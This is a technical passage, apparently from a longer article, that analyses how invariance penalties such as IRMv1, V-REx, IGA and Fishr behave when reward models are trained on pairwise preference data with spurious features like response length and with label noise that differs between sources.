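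Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on a version of Colored MNIST that matched their squared-error example. IRMv1 did about as well as pooled training, although the theory predicted it would do worse, and the failure was generally less visible with logistic loss. They also found that a large enough λ abruptly produced the null predictor when the stable feature agreed with 74.5%, 75.5% and 74.9% of labels in three environments, instead of exactly 75% in each.

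Adding V-REx can remove the counterexample, because the reward model in it has unequal risks, 0.119 and 0.169. Under V-REx alone, the quality-only model has a lower J than that model when λ is above about 85. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) combines pooled training, IRMv1 and V-REx, and proves that the combination solves many of IRMv1's failure cases. The paper keeps IRMv1 partly because V-REx depends more on differences between the sources. On a modified Colored MNIST, V-REx's performance fell more sharply than IRMv1's as the two training environments became more alike.

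## What does Fishr match under a pairwise loss?

V-REx compares risk across sources, and IRMv1 tests a single derivative of each source's risk. Gradient-matching methods use more information, since the loss gradient has one entry per model weight. IGA and Fish compare the average gradient across sources, whereas Fishr compares the variance of per-example gradients within each source. At the true reward model, the average gradient is zero in every source, but the variance generally differs between sources.

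### Matching average gradients

Let g_e be the gradient of the source risk R_e with respect to the model's weights. Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, introduced inter-environment gradient alignment (IGA), which penalises the variance of these vectors across sources:

P_e = ‖g_e − ḡ‖²,

where ḡ is the mean of the g_e. Their objective measures the risk after one extra gradient step. *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) gives a simpler version that adds the penalty to the ordinary risks. In small batches, sampling noise in each g_e inflates the penalty. Koyama and Yamaguchi could not train a good model that way and used all the training data at every step.

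Shi, Seely and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization*, reward gradients for pointing in the same direction. Their objective subtracts the average inner product over all pairs of sources:

(1/K) Σ_e R_e − γ · 2/(K(K − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} g_i · g_j.

If g_i · g_j is positive, a small gradient step that lowers the risk in one source also lowers it in the other. Optimising the inner product directly requires second derivatives, so the Fish algorithm approximates it. Fish copies the model, updates the copy on one batch from each source in random order, then moves the original part of the way towards the copy. When the steps are small, the result is an ordinary training step plus a push towards a larger inner product. The approximation is not always close in practice. *Domain Generalization via Pareto Optimal Gradient Matching* (2025) found that the angles between Fish's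 gradient and those of the sources fluctuated considerably.

Shi and colleagues point out that IGA changes nothing if the pooled solution is already optimal in every source, because all the average gradients are then zero. The inner product has a different weakness. It also rewards large gradients, and under the Bradley–Terry loss, gradients are largest on misranked pairs. Suppose a reward model uses only one feature, which is always 1 higher in the preferred response in both of two sources. The inner product is 0.25 when the feature's weight is 0 and 0.014 when it is 2. The extra term therefore pulls the weight down, even though the feature has the same relationship to preference in both sources.

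### The Fishr algorithm

Ramé and colleagues argue that averaging the gradients in a source hides how much its examples disagree. If g_i is the gradient for example i, Fishr computes the vector

v_e = 1/(n_e − 1) · Σ_i (g_i − g_e)²,

squaring each entry separately. The penalty is P_e = ‖v_e − v̄‖², where v̄ is the mean of the v_e over the sources. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw a batch from each source and compute the mean of the source risks.
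2. Compute the gradient for each example separately, but only for the weights of the last layer. Standard software returns only the batch average, so the paper uses an extension called BackPACK.
3. Compute the variance of each entry within each source, which gives v_e.
4. Update a moving average of v_e, keeping a share ρ of the old average and adding a share 1 − ρ of the new value. The paper uses values of ρ between 0.9 and 0.99 because a single batch gives a noisy estimate.
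5. Compute the squared distance of each source's vector from the mean vector, average over sources and multiply by λ. During a warm-up period (by default the first 1,500 of 5,000 steps), λ is zero, so that the network first learns predictive features.
6. Update the whole network. The last-layer gradients depend on the features, so the penalty also changes earlier layers.

Fishr adds little memory use or training time because it is restricted to the last layer. On an image dataset with seven classes, it added 0.2% to memory use and 2.7% to training time. On one with 345 classes, it added 7.0% and 6.5%. Ramé and colleagues estimate that Fish takes K times as long as pooled training, and IGA about K + 1 times as long.

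The moving average changes what λ means. Only the newest batch contributes to the penalty's gradient, with a factor of 1 − ρ, so the Fishr paper divides the averages by 1 − ρ and states that this makes the penalty's strength independent of ρ. But the division also multiplies the distance between sources by 1/(1 − ρ), and the gradient of a squared distance is proportional to that distance. If the variances are steady, ρ = 0.95 makes the penalty's gradient 20 times as large as it would be without averaging. A published λ for Fishr therefore also needs to be corrected for this factor before it is used in J.

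### The gradient of a preference pair

Most reward models end in a linear layer, the reward head, which computes r = u·h + b from the representation h of a prompt and response. Let Δ be the representation of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The margin is m = u·Δ, and the gradient of the loss with respect to u is

−σ(−m) Δ.

The factor σ(−m) is the prediction error, the probability the model gives to the losing response. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai et al., 2025) uses this formula to show that the size of an update depends on the distance between the two representations as well as on the error.

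The formula also shows that the IRMv1 derivative G_e equals u·g_e. IRMv1 therefore measures the average gradient g_e only along the current head weights u, while gradient matching with IGA compares every entry of g_e.

To separate the causes of gradient variance, write the pair in a fixed order that does not depend on the label. Let δ be the first representation minus the second, q = σ(u·δ) the model's probability that the first response wins, and p the true probability. The gradient is then (q − z)δ, where z is 1 if the first response wins and 0 otherwise. For a given pair, the expected square of entry k is

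[(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] · δ_k².

The first part, (q − p)², is miscalibration, which training can remove. The second, p(1 − p), is label uncertainty, which remains even in the true reward model. Wrong labels increase this uncertainty by moving p towards one half. Both parts are multiplied by the squared feature difference. Entry k of v_e is the average of the whole expression over the source's pairs, minus the square of the average gradient.

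Fishr compares less in a reward model trained on pairwise preferences than in a classifier. In a two-class classifier, the gradient for the bias b is the prediction error. Ramé and colleagues show that the uncentred variance of this gradient (without subtracting the squared mean) is the source's mean squared error. They describe Fishr as a version of V-REx that adapts to the features, since the bias entry compares overall errors and the other entries compare errors weighted by squared features. A reward model's bias never receives a gradient, so Fishr compares only the weighted errors.

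Fishr can match a reward model's gradient variances across sources without equalising its risks. Suppose the true reward is a single feature with a weight of 1, and this feature differs by 1 between the two responses in every pair from one source and by 4.7 in every pair from another. At the true reward model, the gradient variance is 0.197 in both sources, but the risks are 0.582 and 0.051.

A classifier with many classes also has a separate error for each class, so Fishr can detect that one class is harder to predict in one source than in another. The seven-class model above has 2,048 features and 14,343 last-layer weights, including seven biases. A reward head on the same features has 2,048 weights, excluding its bias, and all their gradients contain the same error, σ(−m). The entries of v_e differ only in how they weight that error across pairs.

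For a feature that is either present or absent, such as a bulleted list, δ_k is zero unless exactly one response has it. Entry k of the variance therefore depends on both how common such pairs are and the errors on them. If lists are unrelated to the label and every margin is zero, entry k is 0.05 in a source where 20% of pairs have a list in exactly one response, and 0.15 where 60% do.

With the smaller head, a developer could also compare covariances between gradient entries, which Fishr ignores to save memory. The covariance matrix for 2,048 weights has 4.2 million entries, compared with about 500 billion for the 345-class model. However, Ramé and colleagues found no improvement from the full matrix on Colored MNIST.

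### Gradient variance and curvature

Ramé and colleagues justify matching variances by the link between these variances and the curvature of the loss. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the source risk, describes how quickly the risk rises as the weights move away from a minimum. If the curvature along some direction is 0.1 in source A and 2 in source B, a change in the weights that raises the risk in A by 0.01 raises it in B by 0.2. Weights with almost equal risk in A can therefore have very different risks in B. They prove that the worst such inconsistency depends on the difference in risks and the difference in curvature, provided the weights are a minimum in every source and the risk is quadratic around it.

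Computing Hessians during training is expensive, so the argument replaces them in three steps:

- The Hessian is close to the Fisher information, which is the expected squared gradient if labels are drawn from the model's own probabilities.
- The Fisher information is close to its empirical version, which uses the recorded labels.
- The empirical version matches the gradient variance (apart from a constant factor) if the average gradient is zero.

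Fishr uses only the diagonal of these matrices.

For a linear reward head with fixed features, the first step is exact. The second derivative for weight k is q(1 − q)δ_k² whichever response wins, and drawing labels from the model gives the same expected squared gradient. The second step is exact on average if the model is calibrated, because then q = p. The table shows what happens when the model is not calibrated, for a pair with a feature difference of 1 in which labellers prefer the better response 80% of the time.

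| Model's probability for the better response | Miscalibration | Label uncertainty | Expected squared gradient | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
| 0.95 | 0.023 | 0.160 | 0.183 | 0.048 |
| 0.99 | 0.036 | 0.160 | 0.196 | 0.010 |

For an overconfident model, the squared gradient is many times the curvature, and the two change in opposite directions as confidence grows. The paper acknowledges that the second step lacks a full theoretical justification and holds only under strong assumptions. It reports cosine similarities above 0.99 between gradient variances and Hessian diagonals on Colored MNIST, but cosine similarity ignores scale. If the variance were twice the curvature in one source and equal to it in another, both similarities would still be 1, and Fishr would penalise a difference between the sources that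 is not present in their Hessians.

The third step requires the mean gradient to be zero in each source, but pooled training only makes the mean across sources zero. The difference seems to matter little in practice, since Ramé and colleagues got similar results with and without subtracting the squared mean.

### Feature scale

Both the gradient variance and the curvature contain the squared feature difference, so they can differ between sources that follow the same preference rule. For example, suppose a feature has no effect on preferences, and the two responses in each pair differ in it by 1 in a "narrow" source and by 2 in a "wide" source. In both sources, the response with more of the feature wins half the time. At the null reward, σ(−m) is 0.5 for every pair, so the gradient is −Δ/2.

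| | Narrow source | Wide source |
|---|---|---|
| Feature difference Δ | ±1 | ±2 |
| Gradient | ±0.5 | ±1 |
| Average gradient | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient variance | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Source risk | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The V-REx, IRMv1 and IGA penalties are all zero here, but the Fishr penalty is 0.375² = 0.141. At λ = 5, it adds 0.703 to J, which is more than the risk.

*A Causal Framework to Unify Common Domain Generalization Approaches* (2023) proves that, within a certain family of domains, a model that predicts only from causes has the same average gradient in every domain. In the example, the null reward meets this condition because the feature does not affect preferences, but it does not meet Fishr's condition.

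If the feature is the only input to the reward, changing its weight does not help match the gradient variances, which stay at 0.25 and 1.0. All pairs in a source then have the same predicted probability for the response with more of the feature, so their gradients vary only because their labels do.

The network can lower the penalty by shrinking the feature instead. Halving the feature divides the variances by 4 and the penalty by 16, to 0.009. Doubling the head's weight at the same time would leave every reward unchanged, so Fishr's penalty can fall without changing how the model ranks responses. The V-REx and IRMv1 penalties can't fall this way because they depend only on the rewards.

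*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) reaches a related conclusion using a theory from physics. It predicts that IGA can eliminate a spurious feature at a finite penalty weight, while Fishr only shrinks it. In the paper's model, the benefit of a weakly used feature falls with the square of its strength. IGA's penalty falls at the same rate, so a large enough λ can outweigh the benefit however weak the feature becomes. Fishr's penalty falls with the fourth power, so it becomes negligible before the benefit does.

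An experiment by Ramé and colleagues fits this prediction, although it uses a simple linear classifier with fixed features. Pooled training gave each of two spurious features a weight of 3.3 and achieved 57% accuracy in the test domain. Fishr reduced these weights to 1.2 and raised accuracy to 93%.

Feature differences vary in real preference data. Xie, Bai and colleagues compared the categories of RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. In pairs of reasoning answers, which may differ by a single wrong step, the two responses had the closest representations and produced the smallest gradients. Responses in safety pairs, where one may refuse a request and the other comply, were much further apart. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, gradients still grew with the distance between the two responses. If one source contained mostly reasoning pairs and another mostly safety pairs,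 Fishr would penalise this difference too.

### Normalising the features

Whether normalisation helps depends on what it rescales. Dividing a feature by its standard deviation across all sources scales every difference by the same factor, so the variance in the wide source would still be four times that in the narrow one.

Layer normalisation rescales each response's representation separately, but similar responses still have similar representations afterwards. For example, two vectors of length 1 are 0.17 apart if the angle between them is 10°, and 1.41 apart if it is 90°. The squared distances differ by a factor of about 66. Xie, Bai and colleagues tried layer normalisation before the reward head and report that the disparity in distances remained.

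Dividing the feature differences by their typical size within each source would make both variances 0.25 in the example. But if the reward model itself used these rescaled features, the preference rule might no longer be the same in both sources. A feature with a true weight of 1 would need a weight of 1 in the narrow source and 2 in the wide one. The scale of a new source would also be unknown.

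Normalising only the penalty, by dividing entry k of v_e by the source's mean squared difference in feature k, is safer and leaves the reward function unchanged. This removes the penalty for a feature that has no effect, but not for one that matters. With a true weight of 1, the better response is preferred in 73% of narrow pairs and 88% of wide ones. At the true reward model, the gradient variances for narrow and wide pairs are 0.197 and 0.420 before normalisation, and 0.197 and 0.105 after it. The remaining gap comes from label uncertainty, since labellers agree more often when responses differ more.

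Xie, Bai and colleagues instead normalise each pair with NormBT, which multiplies the pair's loss by μ/‖Δ‖, where μ is a running average of ‖Δ‖. NormBT is a training loss for a single pool of data, but the same weight could be applied to the gradients in Fishr. All sources would have to share one μ, because separate averages would restore the original difference in scale. In the example, the two variances would then be equal at the null reward. With many features, this normalises only the overall length of Δ, so individual entries could still differ between sources. It would also give more weight to pairs of near-identical responses, whose labels may be mostly noise. Xie, Bai and colleagues acknowledge this risk for NormBT.

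## Can the penalties tell response quality from response length?

The penalties face a harder test when the unwanted feature, length, predicts the labels better than the wanted one, quality. Suppose two sources, A and B, supply equal numbers of pairs. Labellers prefer the better response in 75% of pairs from each source, and the longer response in 90% of pairs from A and 80% from B. Quality and length are independent given the label. Kamath and colleagues use the same proportions in one version of their two-feature model of Colored MNIST. Labels are equally noisy in A and B. If they were noisier in B, quality would also predict them less well there, and the results below would change.

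### Quality alone or length alone

A reward model can add a bonus for the better response, for the longer one, or for both. The table gives the mean risk and the three penalties with each bonus at its best value for the pooled data. The Fishr column assumes the model represents each feature as a difference of +1 or −1 between the two responses.

| Reward model | Quality bonus | Length bonus | Mean risk | V-REx penalty | IRMv1 penalty | Fishr penalty |
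|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null reward | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 | 0.0012 |
| Quality only | 1.10 | 0 | 0.562 | 0 | 0 | 0.0004 |
| Length only | 0 | 1.73 | 0.423 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 0.0022 |
| Both (pooled training) | 1.10 | 1.73 | 0.354 | 0.0047 | 0.0033 | 0.0013 |

With a length bonus of t and no quality bonus, the loss on a pair is t higher when the shorter response wins than when the longer one wins. The shorter response wins 10 percentage points more often in B, so B's risk is 0.1t higher, and the variance of the two risks is (0.05t)² = 0.0025t². At t = 1.73 this variance is 0.0075, which is small compared with the 0.14 difference in mean risk between the length-only and quality-only models, so the quality-only model has the lower J only when λ is above 19.

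Even that threshold is too low, because shrinking the length-only model's bonus reduces its variance. If t takes its best value for each λ, the quality-only model has the lower J only above λ ≈ 45, where t has fallen to 0.76. Shrinking the bonus helps much less under IRMv1, whose penalty here is t²[(σ(t) − 0.85)² + 0.0025], because the first term in the brackets grows when the bonus is too small for the two sources on average. The IRMv1 threshold is therefore about 19.5, even with the best t for each λ.

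### Rewards that use both features

A reward model can use both quality and length, and one that does has a lower J than a model that uses only one of them. Under V-REx at λ = 45, the quality-only and length-only models both have J ≈ 0.562, while a model with a quality bonus of 1.10 and a length bonus of 0.86 has J = 0.450.

Every positive length bonus makes the risk lower in A than in B, so V-REx penalises it. But adding a small bonus b to the quality-only model lowers the mean risk by about 0.26b and raises the variance by only about 0.0014b². For any finite λ, a small enough b therefore lowers the mean risk by more than it raises the penalty, so the quality-only model never minimises J.

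The V-REx weights on the sources determine where the minimum is. The weights average 1, so the weighted risk is the risk on an extrapolated source in which the longer response wins some share r of pairs. The minimum is the best reward model for that source, with a quality bonus of 1.10 and a length bonus of log(r/(1 − r)). At λ = 100, r is 64%, although the longer response wins at least 80% of pairs in the actual data. As λ grows, r approaches 50% and the length bonus approaches zero.

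The next table shows the minimum of J for several values of λ. As in earlier sections, labellers in the new source prefer the longer response in 30% of pairs. The quality-only model has a risk of 0.56 on this source.

| λ | V-REx: length bonus | V-REx: risk in new source | IRMv1: quality bonus | IRMv1: length bonus | IRMv1: risk in new source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.73 | 1.11 |
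| 10 | 1.37 | 0.95 | 1.29 | 1.57 | 1.01 |
| 45 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 1.45 | 1.15 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 1.43 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 1.22 | 0.16 | 0.59 |

Under V-REx, the length bonus drops below the quality bonus at λ ≈ 24. At larger λ, the model ranks the better response first even when it is shorter. The remaining length bonus still does harm, and at λ = 45 the model's risk in the new source is higher than the null reward's.

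IRMv1 removes the length bonus more slowly and also changes the quality bonus. Cutting the length bonus alone would leave the rewards too close together in both sources, which IRMv1 penalises. Raising the quality bonus restores the average scale. As λ increases, the quality bonus rises from 1.10 to about 1.45 and then falls.

With these proportions, only the null reward and the quality-only model have an IRMv1 penalty of exactly zero. In the counterexample from the section on IRMv1, a model with a length bonus also had zero penalty, but this occurs only when quality agrees with more than 91.7% of labels. Kamath and colleagues likewise find that, with squared error and these proportions, the exact constraint behind IRMv1 selects the invariant predictor.

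### Why Fishr penalises the quality-only reward

Unlike V-REx and IRMv1, Fishr depends on which features the network represents as well as on the rewards. If the representation still includes length, the reward head has a weight for it, and this weight has a gradient even when it is zero.

Under the quality-only model, the prediction error σ(−m) is 0.25 when the better response wins and 0.75 when it loses. The gradient for the length weight is this error, with a minus sign if the longer response wins and a plus sign if it loses. Its mean square is 0.1875 in both sources. Its average is −0.300 in A and −0.225 in B, so a length bonus would lower the risk in both, more so in A. Subtracting the squared averages from the mean squares leaves variances of 0.098 in A and 0.137 in B, and the difference between them produces the penalty of 0.0004.

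The version of Fishr that does not subtract the squared average gradient would give a penalty of zero here, although the two versions performed similarly in Ramé and colleagues' experiments.

Setting the length weight to zero therefore does not bring the Fishr penalty to zero. Shrinking the length feature in the representation lowers the penalty, as in the previous section, but the penalty reaches zero only when the network removes the feature entirely. If the features stay fixed, the quality-only model has a lower J than the pooled model above λ ≈ 226. But it is not a minimum under Fishr either, because a small length bonus lowers the mean risk and, to first order, leaves the penalty unchanged.

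### The null reward

The null reward gives every pair a margin of zero, so its risk is log 2 in every source and its V-REx and IRMv1 penalties are zero. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* rules out such trivial solutions by defining its target as the best predictor that uses every invariant feature.

For Fishr, the gradient under the null reward is −Δ/2, so its variance is a quarter of the variance of the representation difference Δ. Fishr's penalty is zero only if each weight's gradient variance is the same in every source. In the example, the gradient variance for quality is 0.1875 in both sources, but for length it is 0.09 in A and 0.16 in B, which gives the penalty of 0.0012. A network can reduce the penalty to zero by giving both responses in each pair the same representation, but this also discards information about quality.

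The null reward has J = 0.693 at every λ, which is always higher than the quality-only model's J under V-REx and IRMv1, but training under IRMv1 can still get stuck near the null reward. A model that can use quality but not length, with a quality bonus of a, has an IRMv1 penalty of a²(σ(a) − 0.75)². This penalty is zero at a = 0 and a = 1.10, and peaks at 0.0041 in between. When λ exceeds about 16, J has a barrier between the two points. At λ = 100, a bonus that starts at zero stops growing at 0.02. V-REx creates no such barrier because both sources have the same risk at every value of a. Training without a penalty at first, as Fishr does during its warm-up, lets the bonus grow past the barrier before the penalty applies.

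### Why some penalties shrink a feature and others eliminate it

The analysis by Wang and colleagues, which the previous section used to compare IGA with Fishr, also explains why V-REx never quite removes the length bonus. It uses Landau theory, which physicists use to describe how a material becomes magnetised as it cools. Wang and colleagues use it to examine whether a learned feature's weight is stable at zero or whether a small weight grows.

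In their model, a feature has a strength w in the representation and a weight θ in the last layer, so its total effect on the prediction is β = wθ. With squared error, the risk in source e is a constant plus

−c_e β + ½ q_e β²,

where c_e measures how well the feature predicts the label and q_e is its mean square. Weight decay, an extra cost on large weights, adds ½μ(w² + θ²).

Near zero, a penalty can add terms of second order in w and θ, or only terms of fourth order and above. The paper studies both kinds in one objective:

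F = −a wθ + ½(m + λ₄γ) w²θ² + ½(μ + λ₂γ) w² + ½μθ².

Here a is the average benefit of using the feature, m is the curvature of the loss and γ measures how much the feature varies between sources. The coefficients λ₂ and λ₄ set the strength of the second-order and fourth-order terms. To find the minimum, first solve for θ at a given w, which gives θ = aw/(μ + (m + λ₄γ)w²). Substituting this into F leaves a function of w alone. Zero is its only minimum when a² ≤ μ(μ + λ₂γ). Otherwise the feature keeps a weight of

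|β| = (|a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ).

The second-order term reduces the weight's numerator, which reaches zero at a finite λ₂, while the fourth-order term only increases the denominator. With values from one of the paper's experiments (a = 0.5, m = 2.25, γ = 1, μ = 0.2), the unpenalised weight is 0.133. A second-order term reduces it to zero at λ₂ = 1.05. A fourth-order term of the same strength reduces it to 0.091, and even at λ₄ = 100 the weight is still 0.003.

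The effect of a penalty then depends mainly on its lowest-order term. Bars denote averages over sources.

| Penalty | Form near zero | Order in w and θ | Predicted effect as λ grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | Var(c)(w² + θ²) + … | Second | Eliminates the feature at a finite λ |
| V-REx | Var(c)β² + … | Fourth | Shrinks it gradually |
| Fishr | Var(ν)w⁴ + …, where ν is the gradient variance when w = 1 and β = 0 | Fourth | Shrinks it gradually |
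| IRMv1 | c̄²̄ β² − 2 c̄q̄ β³ + q̄²̄ β⁴, each coefficient being the average of the product | Fourth, then sixth and eighth | Can be non-monotonic, with sudden drops |

The IRMv1 terms come from expanding (q_eβ² − c_eβ)². For each source, the squared expression is zero at β = 0 and at that source's best weight, c_e/q_e, and positive in between. A feature's weight can therefore stay near its original value as λ rises and then drop suddenly.

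V-REx has only fourth-order and higher terms if the null predictor has the same risk in every source. Preference data always meets this condition, because the null reward has a risk of log 2 whatever the labels are. If the null predictor's risk differs between sources, V-REx also has a second-order term, which can suppress or strengthen the feature.

### From squared error to pairwise preferences

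Wang and colleagues show that logistic loss has the same form as squared error near zero, but with different coefficients, which must be derived again for each penalty. For a small margin m, the Bradley–Terry loss is approximately log 2 − m/2 + m²/8. In the quality-and-length example, a length bonus b with no quality bonus then has a V-REx penalty of 0.0025b², as before, and an IRMv1 penalty of about 0.125b². The IRMv1 penalty is 50 times as large because it depends on how well length predicts the labels on average, while the V-REx penalty depends only on the difference between A and B. For the same reason, IRMv1 initially penalizes a quality bonus too.

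IGA's predicted threshold also applies here. At the quality-only model, the average gradients for length differ by 0.075 between A and B. If the network represents length with strength w and gives it a weight θ, the IGA penalty is about 0.0014(w² + θ²), and the fall in mean risk is about 0.26wθ. Without weight decay, λ times the penalty exceeds this fall for every small w and θ once λ is above about 93. At that λ, V-REx still leaves a length bonus of 0.59.

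The analysis is less informative when margins are far from zero. Its formula for the remaining weight is exact for squared error, but for the logistic (Bradley–Terry) loss it is only an approximation near zero. A reward model that already uses quality has margins well away from zero, which is why the V-REx coefficient for length falls from 0.0025 to 0.0014 in the example. The IRMv1 penalty grows without limit as β grows under squared error, but it can be small for large margins under the logistic loss. The sudden drops predicted for IRMv1 may therefore occur at different points, or not at all, in a reward model that fits its training labels closely.

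### Tests with simple models and images

Wang and colleagues first tested the predictions on models with a single feature. They set up 52 cases in which a penalty should eliminate the feature at a finite strength, and estimated that strength from trained models. They discarded 24 cases that had too few usable points. Among the remaining 28, the measured strengths followed the predicted ones in the cases they plotted.

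They then trained models with one stable feature, one shortcut and four noise features on four environments. V-REx and Fishr shrank the shortcut gradually, while IRMv1 followed a non-monotonic path. Small neural networks showed the same broad patterns, but at different penalty strengths. With fewer samples, the penalties damaged the stable feature sooner, which matters for small preference datasets.

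The test closest to the quality-and-length example used handwritten digits and cross-entropy loss. The network had to tell digits below 5 from the rest, with 25% of the labels flipped. A bright marker in the corner of each image matched 83% to 87% of the labels in the four training environments and 15% in the test environments. In training, digit shape predicted 75% of the labels and the marker about 85% on average, as quality and length do in the example.

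The table gives the effect of the marker on the network's output, relative to pooled training, and two AUC scores. AUC is the chance that the network scores a random image from one class above a random image from the other, so guessing gives 0.5. The first score uses the true digit labels and averages the output with and without the marker. The second uses the noisy labels in the test environments.

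| Digit images | Method | λ | Marker effect | AUC on true digit labels | AUC in test environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every environment | Pooled training | 0 | 1 | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Same in every environment | V-REx | 30,000 | 0.006 | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Same in every environment | Fishr | 30,000,000 | 0.008 | 0.978 | 0.735 |
| Different in each environment | Pooled training | 0 | 1 | 0.977 | 0.217 |
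| Different in each environment | V-REx | 1,000 | 0.088 | 0.961 | 0.545 |
| Different in each environment | Fishr | 1,000,000 | 0.150 | 0.967 | 0.552 |
| Different in each environment | Fishr | 10,000,000 | 0.013 | 0.914 | 0.543 |

When every environment contained the same digits and the same flipped labels, V-REx and Fishr removed nearly all of the marker's effect and kept the digit feature. The test score was close to 0.75, the best a digit classifier can do with these noisy labels. When each environment had different digits, the penalties also reacted to small differences between the images. Suppressing the marker then weakened the digit feature more, and the test score stayed near 0.55. The environments in this second setting also had fewer images, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two changes. The second setting is closer to preference datasets, which rarely share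 prompts and responses.

The results also show that the order of a penalty does not determine which method works best. IGA, which should be able to remove a shortcut completely, damaged the digit feature earlier than V-REx and Fishr did, even when all environments shared the same digits. A second-order penalty can remove a useful feature as well as a shortcut.

### Combinations of spurious features

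With more than one unwanted feature, a reward model can satisfy the penalties exactly without using quality. Suppose preferred responses exceed rejected ones by an average of 1 unit of length in A and 0.5 in B. For the use of lists, the averages are 0.5 in A and 1 in B. Both differences are normally distributed with variance 1 and independent given the label. Their sum then has the same distribution in both sources. Divided by √2, it has a mean of 1.06 and a variance of 1.

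A reward based on this sum ranks 86% of pairs as the labellers do in both sources, compared with 75% for a reward based only on quality. Its risk and its best scale are the same in both sources, so the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties are zero. The Fishr penalty is also zero if the network represents only the sum. This reward has a lower J than the quality-only model at every λ, but it would do no better than guessing in a new source where labellers like length as much as they dislike lists.

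*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that this is a general problem. The paper assumes unlimited data and normally distributed features. Some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while others have means and variances that may change between environments. Pairwise differences fit the paper's model well because swapping the two responses reverses the sign of every feature difference, just as the feature means in the model reverse sign with the label.

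Let E be the number of environments and d the number of features that vary. If the data are a linear mixture of the features and the representation is linear too, the result depends on which number is larger:

- If E > d, every representation that meets the full IRM condition with a non-zero predictor uses only invariant features, apart from degenerate cases.
- If E ≤ d and the average feature vectors of the environments are linearly independent, some representation meets the condition, uses varying features and has a lower risk than the best invariant predictor.

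IRMv1 also fails in the second case, because the full condition requires a zero gradient for every last-layer weight, which makes the single derivative in IRMv1 zero too. The guarantee in the first case does not necessarily hold for IRMv1, since it penalizes only that one derivative.

For V-REx, the paper proves the same failure at every λ if E ≤ d, the averages are linearly independent and the varying features have the same variance in every environment. A second result gives a predictor that uses only varying features, even when the variances differ. For that result, risk is the share of wrong predictions instead of logistic loss, and the combined feature must separate the labels clearly better than all the invariant features together. A developer with three preference datasets would meet E > d only if at most two unwanted features varied between them.

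If the data can be any one-to-one function of the features and the representation can be nonlinear, the paper constructs a predictor that ignores the varying features near the training data and uses them everywhere else. With 100 varying features of variance 1, this predictor can match the invariant predictor on all but about 4 in a million training examples. Its IRM penalty is correspondingly small, and its V-REx penalty, computed as the variance of its error rates, is below 10⁻¹¹. But in an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like the pooled predictor on nearly every input. If the varying features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough there, and the pooled predictor's use of them helped in every training environment, the constructed predictor gets almost every answer wrong.

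This last result proves that such a predictor exists but doesn't show that gradient descent would find it. Kamath and colleagues point out that it relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise where the training data lie. This would be harder with preference datasets that contain similar kinds of prompts and responses. The sum of length and lists works even when the datasets overlap, because it applies the same simple rule to every pair.

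## What happens when label noise differs between sources?

In the quality-and-length example, quality predicted the labels equally well in both sources, but public preference datasets differ in how reliable their labels are. If one source has more wrong labels than another, even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly has unequal risks across the sources, so the penalties can push training away from that model.

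### Agreement between annotators

Researchers often report agreement as a weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The values in the first two rows of the table come from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the next two from *HelpSteer2* (2024), and the last from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025).

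| Dataset | Annotations counted | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, preferences | All | 0.268 |
| HelpSteer2, preferences inferred from ratings | All | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings | Initial annotations | 0.465 |
| HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings | The three that agree most, after other quality checks | 0.706 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, preferences | The three that agree most, without high-disagreement samples | 0.890 |

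Much of the difference between these values comes from filtering. To convert a kappa to a flip rate, suppose two annotators each pick the wrong response independently with probability ε, and disagree only because of these errors. They agree with probability (1 − ε)² + ε², so for a two-way choice kappa is (1 − 2ε)². Flip rates of 5% and 25% would give kappas of 0.81 and 0.25, close to the highest and lowest values in the table.

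Real disagreement doesn't fit these assumptions. Zhang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Factors such as verbosity, complexity or an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75% of the disagreements. Errors in the responses, which annotators can miss or weigh differently, played a part in only 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of the HelpSteer2 cases that Zhang and colleagues examined. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls disagreement "noise" when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines and "signal" when it reflects annotators' beliefs and experience, and only noise in this sense resembles a label flip.

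Annotators can also agree on the wrong response, for example if length sways them all in the same way. A dataset that records the majority vote of three annotators, each independently wrong 25% of the time, has a flip rate of 15.6%, although any two of them disagree on 37.5% of pairs. Individual annotators can be inconsistent too. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the median annotator in the PRISM dataset gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar prompts they had rated.

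*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated noise more directly, using Cleanlab, a program that flags labels likely to be wrong. Cleanlab flagged 1.4% of samples in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP, a dataset from online forums. These are not flip rates for pairs either, because the paper's reward models learn from labels on single responses, and a poor response that beat a worse one can look mislabelled even if the comparison was right. But the estimates differ by a factor of more than 30, so a developer who merges such datasets should not assume equal noise.

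### The effect of random flips on risk

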